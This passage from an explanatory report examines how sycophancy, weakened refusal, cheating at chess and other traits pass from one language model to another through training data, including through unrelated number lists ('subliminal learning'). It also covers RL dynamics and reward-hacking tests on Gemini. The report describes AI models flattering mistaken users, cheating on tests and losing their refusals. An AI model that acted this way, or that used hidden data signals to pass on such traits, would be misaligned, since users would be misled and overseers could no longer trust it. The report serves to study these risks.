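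A new model trained on old refusals can also learn an outdated policy. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new method, called safe completions, that trains a model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, for instance by answering a sensitive biology question in general terms. OpenAI reports that this made answers safer and more helpful than those of o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. A developer that makes such a change can't simply reuse the old model's refusals, even if they followed the old policy correctly.

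### Why one answer can't reveal sycophancy

Suppose a student writes, "I think the answer is 12. Is that right?" and the assistant says yes. If the answer is 12, this is a good training example, but it would look the same whether the assistant had worked the problem out or would have agreed with any number.

To detect sycophancy, researchers have to compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without a user's suggestion. *Check My Work?* (2025) made this comparison and found that correct suggestions from a student generally raised the models' accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to the student's suggestion. Someone who saw only the conversations with correct suggestions would have concluded that the models were doing well.

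For the same reason, checking answers for accuracy doesn't remove sycophancy. If users propose an answer in each of 1,000 prompts and 800 of them are right, a predecessor that always answers correctly agrees with those 800 and corrects the other 200. A predecessor that agrees with everyone gets the same 800 right and the other 200 wrong, and the accuracy check deletes the wrong ones. The remaining 800 answers could be word for word the same as the accurate predecessor's, but none of them corrects a mistaken user.

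A developer could notice the gap by grouping the prompts by whether the user was right, but this works only for questions with known answers. When someone asks for an opinion on a poem or a business plan, there may be no fact to check the praise against.

### When the scorer rewards agreement

Selection can make sycophancy more common in the data. Suppose the predecessor gives in to mistaken users in 30% of its answers, and the scorer picks the sycophantic answer in 60% of pairs that contain only one. Selecting one answer from each pair then raises the share to 34%. A scorer that checks the facts would lower it. People and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so a scorer trained on their judgments can favor sycophancy too.

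The same preference can affect RL. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed changes to the training rewards, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode shows how a model can become sycophantic through its own training, before its outputs are used to train a successor. It isn't evidence of inheritance, because OpenAI hasn't said that it trained a later model on the withdrawn version's answers.

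OpenAI also changed the instructions given to the version of GPT-4o that stayed in use, though it says such changes have less effect than post-training. When training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a test using ChatGPT-like conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 may have inherited some sycophancy through its data, but its own training outweighed that effect.

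### Students of sycophantic teachers

Researchers have seldom tested whether sycophancy passes to a student through a teacher's ordinary answers. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) trained a teacher that agreed with users' false statements more than 90% of the time, but it tested inheritance through number sequences, which the next section covers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer. Some challenges were general, such as "Are you sure?", while others named a specific wrong answer. The researchers recorded how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

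The researchers started with Olmo 3 7B after SFT and trained it further on Ai2's preference data. In about half of these pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 had selected answers from a pool of 23 models. They trained some models with DPO on the pairs and one with SFT on the preferred answers alone.

| Model | Gave in to a bare challenge | Gave in when the user named a wrong answer |
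|---|---|---|
| *Teachers* | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| *Students* | | |
| Olmo 3 7B after its original SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B preferred to Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 81.7% |

Under bare challenges, DPO had a large effect that depended on which teacher wrote the preferred answers. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students. This fits how DPO works, because it trains the student on the difference between the two teachers' answers. Qwen3-32B gave in only 13.6% of the time, but that was more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student trained on this pair became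 far more sycophantic than either teacher.

The data contained almost no visible examples of sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant didn't wrongly give in to any of those corrections. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. By the selection formula, a scorer with that preference rate would cut a 30% rate of false agreement to about 13%. The student's sycophancy rose anyway, so the increase must have come from something other than visible examples of agreement.

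A developer that trains a new model with DPO, treating the predecessor's answers as good and a weaker model's as bad, could therefore turn a mild fault in the predecessor into a much worse one in the new model. How the developer chooses the preferred answers also matters. GPT-4 class judges picked the preferred answers for Tülu 3 8B, another Ai2 model, from a pool of models, and Tülu's rate under bare challenges fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

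The evidence for inheritance through SFT, the usual way to seed a new model, is weaker. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate under bare challenges from 12.5% to 21.3%, already higher than Qwen3-32B's own rate. Other teachers in the pool may have been more sycophantic, or further SFT on almost any answers might have had this effect. The researchers didn't train a comparison model with SFT on a less sycophantic teacher's answers, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. When users named a wrong answer, the student gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B both before and after SFT, and training on answers written largely by that firmer model didn't make the student give in less.

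### Sycophancy that was already there

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that SFT and pretraining contribute more to sycophancy than preference training does. They tested three small open models, including Olmo 3 7B, at each stage of training. On all three benchmarks, each model's sycophancy score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

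SFT had its clearest effect on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how often a model reassures users, avoids direct advice or accepts doubtful assumptions.

| Model | Before post-training | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% |

On a different benchmark, in which users argue against a correct answer, all three models gave in less often after SFT than before post-training. Training on assistants' answers seems to have made the models more soothing and less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure.

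These results appear to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found a large increase in sycophancy during DPO in the same Olmo model. The results probably differ because the users applied different kinds of pressure. In Yang and colleagues' study, users gave reasons and citations. Blank and colleagues found the increase only when users gave no alternative answer. When users named one, Olmo was already giving in almost every time before DPO.

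Yang and colleagues note that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had themselves been through preference training. If an older assistant was rewarded for agreement, a new model could therefore pick up the habit through SFT, and researchers who studied only the new model would attribute it to SFT. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because the frontier models' training recipes aren't public. They found that the SFT datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy, judging by the models' internal activity, tended to involve personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

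A similar average rate of sycophancy in two successive assistants would be poor evidence that one inherited it from the other. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 30 open models across 741 saved checkpoints. Each model was given a short moral story and a verdict presented as its own, and then a user disagreed. Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training began. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining and by 59 points soon after developers added data containing instructions.

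But which stories a model gave in on depended largely on its own post-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict which ones the final Tülu 3 8B gave in on, after allowing for verdicts it changed without any pressure. Predicting from its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%. Two assistants can therefore give in equally often but on quite different questions.

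This suggests a better way to test for inherited sycophancy. A developer could train two successors from the same new base model, one on the predecessor's answers and one on another teacher's, and check whether the first gives in on the same questions as the predecessor. Using Tang and Yen's matched teachers would strengthen the test, because the developer could vary the predecessor's sycophancy while keeping the prompts and the correctness of its answers the same.

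## Traits that pass through unrelated text

The answers that made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic contained almost no visible flattery, but they may have held faint traces of agreeableness because an assistant had written them in reply to people's questions. In 2025 researchers found that a student model can pick up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers, which leave much less room for such traces. They called this effect subliminal learning.

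### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only answers in a strict numerical format, so the word "owl" could not get through. They then trained a second copy of the same model, which had not been given the instruction, on these numbers and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

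The study appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time. This control matters because, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, fine-tuning on almost any data can change how a model answers such open questions.

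Preferences also passed through computer code, and harmful behaviour passed through both numbers and written reasoning. For the reasoning experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the correct answer. The student trained on this reasoning still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. In the number experiment, they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

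The effect is inconsistent. GPT-4.1 nano transmitted a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code. Researchers might focus on the traits that did transfer, which would make the effect look more reliable than it is.

Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had contained a hint about owls that any model could learn from, the Qwen2.5 student should have been influenced too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same checkpoint. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to teachers and students whose base models are the same "or behaviourally matched".

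### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were. The proof is only a few lines long if the loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

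$$\delta = \eta \, J^\top J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The product of the student's change and the teacher's change shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. This guarantee fails if the student starts from different weights, because the gap between the outputs then reflects every difference between the two models, and the product can be negative.

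But a student can move towards its teacher without acquiring the teacher's trait. Suppose each model has only two weights, and both of the teacher's are higher than the student's by 1. If the numbers a model writes depend only on the first weight, training the student on the teacher's numbers raises its first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The student is now closer to the teacher, but if the preference for owls depends only on the second weight, the student hasn't gained any of it.

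The theorem also covers only a single small step, while real students take hundreds or thousands. In the owl experiment, the best-known result, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instruction. $\Delta$ was therefore zero, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

Experiments with small image classifiers help show what happens over many training steps. Cloud and colleagues' student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any digit images or on the outputs that stood for digits. In a similar test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student reached 75% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5%, close to chance, when it didn't. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked such students through training. On 78% of steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student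 towards recognising digits. The average alignment was only 0.0075 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the effect accumulated. Final accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a trait passes from a teacher that was only instructed to have it. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. When they cancelled this vector in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the numbers the teacher generated passed on almost none of this preference. When they did not cancel it, students learned a vector pointing in a similar direction.

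On this account, the vector changes both the animal a model names and the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can predict the numbers better by learning the vector, and so it also learns the preference. In a different model, the vector for the same animal affects numbers differently, so learning to predict the numbers doesn't teach that model to prefer the animal. The account also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't make the model prefer the animal, and students didn't learn the preference either.

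### Sycophancy through numbers

A fondness for owls is harmless, so *Subliminal Corruption* tested whether sycophancy could pass through numbers too. The researchers trained one version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them. The sycophantic version then wrote 10,000 lists of random numbers, and the researchers trained copies of the corrective version on between 100 and 8,000 of those lists.

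After 250 lists, the student's measured sycophancy had risen by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%. With more lists, it varied by about ten points. The researchers call this a sharp transition, but they tried no set sizes between 100 and 250 lists, so they can't say exactly where in that range it happened or how sharp it was. The threshold also comes from one small model and one trait.

The measurement is a bigger problem. The researchers scored sycophancy with a small model that compares texts by meaning. "Yes, the capital of Australia is Sydney" and "No, the capital of Australia isn't Sydney" share a subject and most of their words, so such a model may not reliably separate agreement from correction. Training on any numbers might also have undone some of the student's earlier training to correct people. The researchers trained control students on numbers from the original GPT-2,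 but they plot the jump in sycophancy only for students of the sycophantic teacher. Every student, including the controls, lost about 25% on a public test of reasoning. The study is weak evidence that a modern assistant could inherit sycophancy this way.

### Does the effect depend on cheap training?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights $W_0$, the new matrix is

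$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers in their place, about 0.4% as many.

In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt chose wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 13% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 9%. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of particular settings.

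The first part of that conclusion hasn't held up. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher a preference with a trained steering vector and found that the preference transferred even when they trained all the student's weights. Steering worked in all four models they tried, whereas instructed teachers had a meaningful effect in only one. Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) then faulted the earlier comparison for using only 10,000 examples and for using one learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps.

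In a fuller study in November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. The lowest ranks now passed on the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

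Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times increased trait transfer less than adding new examples did. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set, but that as the set grows, it becomes easier to learn whatever produced the numbers. Penalties that keep weight changes small also increased the transfer, although developers might expect them to suppress it.

Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that passed on the preference most strongly, so their figures show how strong the effect can get, not how strong it usually is. The results still matter for commercial models. A developer building a flagship assistant will probably train all its weights, which weakens the effect, but may use a million or more SFT examples, which strengthens it. However, the experiments used a million examples from one teacher on one narrow task, while a commercial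 dataset covers many tasks and usually draws on several teachers.

Some hidden transfer may also escape the usual tests. In one of Feng's runs with full training, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, then suddenly began to. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly since the start, but common sampling settings never pick very unlikely words, so a developer who only read the student's answers would have missed this rise.

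### From favourite animals to safety and skills

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested a more important trait, the refusal of harmful requests. They used a steering vector to weaken refusal in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by different amounts. Each weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The table shows how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests.

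| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its resistance, while Qwen's became steadily less safe as their teacher did. Konig and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's safety training was harder to change, but they didn't test this. A mild fault in a predecessor might therefore visibly affect one successor but not another.

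These teachers wrote ordinary prose, so the students may have learned partly from visible differences, such as fewer warnings in the answers. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to harmful requests were garbled. The researchers didn't test steering vectors unrelated to refusal, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has a similar effect.

More complex traits can also pass through unrelated text. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in phrases and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%, while a student of the original model stayed at 27%. In another experiment, a teacher steered to cheat at computer chess wrote only numbers. Students trained on these numbers tried to cheat in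 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model before training.

The chess students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens rather than on sampled text. A third experiment compared the two methods, using a teacher that had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French on 24% of such prompts. A student trained on sampled numbers needed millions of lists, and its rate peaked at 17%. Ordinary SFT on a predecessor's answers is closer to training on sampled numbers, the weaker method.

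### Teachers from a different model

Most of the evidence suggests that the effect is blocked or greatly weakened when the student's base model differs from the teacher's. When Dubiński and colleagues trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, about the same as a control student's 9.3%. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's accuracy to 81%, so it could learn the skill. Feng and colleagues found that a preference did transfer between different base models, but only weakly.

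*Subliminal Learning Across Models* seems to contradict this, because it reports passing positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan, among other subjects, between model families. But the experiments used normal-looking text, which can hold faint clues that any model could learn from. One commenter therefore preferred to call the effect "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for transfer that requires the same model. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up studies that support this distinction. In those studies, people and language models could often identify the preference by reading similar data, even after filters had removed every mention of the subject.

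Numbers make a cleaner test, and Tang and colleagues used them with many small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some teacher-student pairs shared the same random weights before pretraining, and others shared the pretraining text or its order. The researchers counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows those students' median increase in that probability, in percentage points.

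| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
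| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between models without a shared starting point, but the effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same pretrained model. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general command of language.

The results also suggest how a teacher's numbers can influence a different model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, the students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Some of the signal therefore came from which numbers the teacher used most. In earlier experiments with larger assistants, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect, so this may be specific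 to small models.

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities passes traits between different models better than training it on the teacher's numbers. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But when they left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

### What this means for a successor

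Hidden transfer should be strongest when the successor continues from its predecessor's weights, because the two models share a starting point. It may also matter least in that case, because the successor already has the predecessor's habits. The data would add something new mainly if the two models had diverged, for example if the developer returned to an earlier checkpoint to remove a fault and then trained on answers from the faulty version. Training on those answers might move the new model back towards the fault even if none of them showed it.

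The same concern applies to specialist models that write data for a final model built on the same base, as in DeepSeek's V3.2. If one specialist learns to cheat on coding tests during RL, its honest-looking answers could in principle pass some of that tendency to the final model. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from two versions of Olmo 3 with different post-training helped predict each other's outputs, so separate post-training doesn't necessarily remove the link between models that share a base.

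Changing the base model largely prevents traits from passing through unrelated text. DeepSeek's V3 was much larger than V2.5, so the two couldn't have started from the same weights, and results from the number experiments suggest that transfer between such a pair would be weak at most. Any model can still learn tics, refusals or flattery that appear in the text. A developer may also reuse much of its old pretraining text. In Tang and colleagues' OLMo experiments, sharing that text helped transfer slightly more than sharing initial weights, although neither helped nearly as much as using the same model.

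None of these experiments tested a released assistant and a successor built on a new base model. Researchers usually gave the teacher one strong trait, trained the student on that teacher's outputs alone, and tested it without further RL. A real predecessor has many weaker traits, and developers mix its answers with other data. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much their results matter in production. They think larger and more varied datasets could strengthen the effect, especially if some examples are related to the trait, but they didn't test this. Subliminal learning is a plausible way for a commercial assistant to inherit a trait, but nobody has shown that one did. Google DeepMind has evidence that inheritance in Gemini has another cause.

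## What later training and repeated reuse do to inherited habits

A new model trains on its predecessor's answers early in post-training, and a lot of training follows. Beam's RL alone ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Some habits inherited from the SFT data disappear during this later training, some grow and some hardly change, although training on that scale could in principle erase them all. The habits that survive show up in the new model's own answers, which may be used to train the next model, so small changes in each generation can add up.

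### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares Gemini models that had only SFT with the production versions, which had gone through every stage. The SFT-only models trained on Gemini's own data mixture.

Besides the refusal tests described earlier, the researchers gave both versions single-prompt ethical dilemmas. A judge model recorded how often each version made the wrong choice and how often it seemed to detect that it was being tested. They also tested for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it couldn't edit, and a judge counted how often it cheated. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had judges search the reasoning and answers for unwanted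 behaviour, though many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

The two versions scored similarly throughout, which the researchers had not expected. The cheating result is perhaps the most surprising, because RL rewards a model for passing tests and so gives it a reason to learn to cheat.

Google DeepMind warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post asked for the base models' scores before SFT, which are needed to separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. Another suggested that Google's safety RL might be weak, in which case we would learn little from the result about a company with stronger RL. The experiment also doesn't show who wrote the SFT answers, but it supports the view that Gemini mostly keeps what it learns from them, whatever their source.

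### Habits that later training did change

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracked how often Ai2's model remarked, in its reasoning, that it was probably being tested. SFT made these remarks much more common, most likely because the SFT data already contained them, especially in answers to safety prompts. DPO then nearly eliminated them, and RL with automatically checked rewards brought them back. A developer who tested the model only after DPO would have concluded that the habit was gone.

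Refusals in Olmo 3 7B followed a similar path, at least up to DPO. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that the model's safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO, mostly because DPO made it less likely to refuse. Ai2 reports that the interpretability company Goodfire also found in experiments that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, even as its general abilities improved.

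However, later training doesn't always weaken caution. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train tool-using models first for safety and then for helpfulness. The effects of the safety training lasted through the second stage, contrary to earlier work.

### An equation for one habit under RL

RL could sharply change how common a habit was in Beam, so Reflection tried to predict which habits RL would affect. Its forecast combines how common a habit is after SFT with how much the reward favours it.

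Reflection trained Beam with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training uses each answer's advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers carries a habit, and their rewards average $g$ standard deviations higher than those of the other answers. Advantages within a group average zero, so the average advantage is $g(1-p)$ for answers with the habit and $-gp$ for the others.

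RL pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its share times its average advantage. The push for the habit is $p \cdot g(1-p)$, and the push against the alternative is the same size. The log-odds of the habit, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore moves by twice that amount, which gives the equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe. Habits with a positive $g$ grow, habits with a negative $g$ shrink, and habits with a $g$ near zero stay about as common as SFT left them. That would explain why a teacher's sentence patterns can outlast RL on mathematics, where the reward depends on the answer and has little to do with phrasing.

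The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes a penalty work slowly on a rare habit. It equals 0.25 for a habit found in half of all answers and about 0.02 for one found in 2% of them. With the same $g$, cutting a habit from 2% to 1% takes more than ten times as much training as cutting one from 50% to 25%. If 2% of answers carry a habit, 72% of groups of 16 answers don't contain it at all, so the penalty can't distinguish between the answers in those groups. Selecting SFT data doesn't have this problem, because a round of selection changes a rare habit by the same proportion whether it starts at 2% or at 0.2%.

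A habit that is rare overall but common in essays would still change quickly under RL on essay prompts.

Reflection fitted the constant to a single training run and reused it for all the others. It took $p$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before RL began. It also derived a companion equation for the average reward $R$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, \sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards within a group. If some answers score much better than others, RL has plenty of room to improve the average, and as the spread shrinks, progress slows. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at $r = 0.79$. A simpler forecast managed 0.46. It assumed that RL would lift the average to the score the model gets when only the best of several attempts counts. Squared, these correlations mean that the equation accounts for about 62%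 of the variation and the simpler forecast for about 21%.

This result concerns gains in reward, not habits. On habits, Reflection reports that the first equation correctly predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, but the paper gives no overall success rate. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced template-like answers and needless formatting.

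In the equation, $g$ is also positive for a phrase that only correlates with higher reward. If Beam's more thorough answers happen to contain a certain phrase, RL makes that phrase more common even though the reward doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's goblins may have spread this way.

Some effects of SFT appear only once RL begins. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its conversational SFT examples to be more concise and less formulaic. This didn't change the model's conversational quality before RL, but the model trained on the rewritten examples improved much faster under the same RL recipe. A developer comparing two sets of the predecessor's answers could easily miss such a difference by testing the models only right after SFT.

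RL can also leave inherited ways of reasoning in place. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (July 2026) points out that rewards usually depend on what a model does, not on how it got there. Two models that started with different mixes of strategies could therefore behave alike after RL but reason differently. The models may also have learned those strategies before SFT. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL amplifies behaviours learned during pretraining, so a habit that becomes common during RL need not have come from the predecessor's answers.

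### Following a habit through repeated rounds

The formula for a single round of selection extends naturally to several. In the earlier example, a scorer that slightly preferred compliments ($w$ = 0.6) raised the share of answers that open with one from 2% to 2.4%. If the next model reproduces that share and its answers go through the same selection, the share rises again:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.2\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

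The share of answers that open with a compliment is 4.9% after five rounds, 11.4% after ten, and more than half after 21. While the habit is rare, its share grows by a factor of about 1.2 each round.

A filter that deletes a fraction $c$ of the answers with compliments counteracts this. Each round then multiplies their share by about $1.2(1-c)$, so the share falls when $c$ is more than about one sixth. The table shows the share after selection and filtering.

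| Share of carriers that the filter removes | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

A filter that removes one in five of the answers containing the habit is enough to stop its growth, even when nearly every answer has it. The share that must be removed hardly depends on how common the habit has become. Adding answers written by people would also work, and nobody would have to find the habit first. If none of those answers contain the compliment, the habit shrinks once they make up more than a sixth of the data.

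A rare habit spreads much faster when more answers are drawn per prompt. With 30 answers per prompt and the same small bonus for compliments, each round nearly doubles the share of a rare habit. Five rounds take it from 2% to roughly 40%, and a filter has to catch about half of the answers with the habit to stop the growth. Meta drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt for Llama 3 and ran six rounds of post-training, so this much growth could in principle happen within one project, before any successor exists.

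This calculation assumes that a model shows a habit exactly as often as its training data does. If a successor gives the compliment only four fifths as often as its data does, each round multiplies the compliment's share by 0.96, and the habit slowly dies out without any filter. A student can also show a habit more often than its teachers. DPO on answers from two Qwen models made Olmo more sycophantic than either of them. The calculation also assumes that the scorer's preference stays at 60%, that all the data come from the predecessor, and that RL between rounds doesn't change the habit. Beam's equation implies that the last assumption is reasonable for a rare habit but not for a common one that the reward favours.

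The sixth also assumes that deleting carriers removes their influence on the student. Google DeepMind found cases in Gemini where dropping certain prompts left a trait in place, but having another model answer the same prompts removed it.

### What each learner adds

Psychologists and linguists have studied such chains for much longer than AI researchers have. They call it iterated learning when one person learns something and passes it on to the next, who passes it on in turn. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it in 1932 to expose people's hidden biases.

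*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned how one quantity depended on another, and their answers were then used to teach the next participant. Within one to four generations, the answers settled into a straight line on which both quantities rise together, whatever relationship the chain began with. The final answers reflected what people expect to find and kept almost no trace of the original lesson.

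Griffiths and Kalish proved a general version of this in 2007 for learners who reason by Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with prior expectations. Such a chain converges to the expectations that the learners began with. For a single habit, a simple version of the calculation looks like this. A learner sees $n$ examples, a share $p_t$ of which carry the habit. Before seeing them it expected a share $m$, and it gives this expectation the same weight as $a$ examples. The average share in its own output is then

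$$p_{t+1} = \frac{n\,p_t + a\,m}{n + a}$$

Each generation closes a fraction $a/(n+a)$ of the gap between the current share and $m$. With 900 examples ($n$) and an expectation worth 100 ($a$), the gap shrinks by 10% per generation, and about 35% of it remains after ten generations. With 100,000 examples, it shrinks by 0.1% per generation. Chazelle and Wang showed that a chain can indefinitely preserve what is taught if the training sessions grow slightly longer with each generation.

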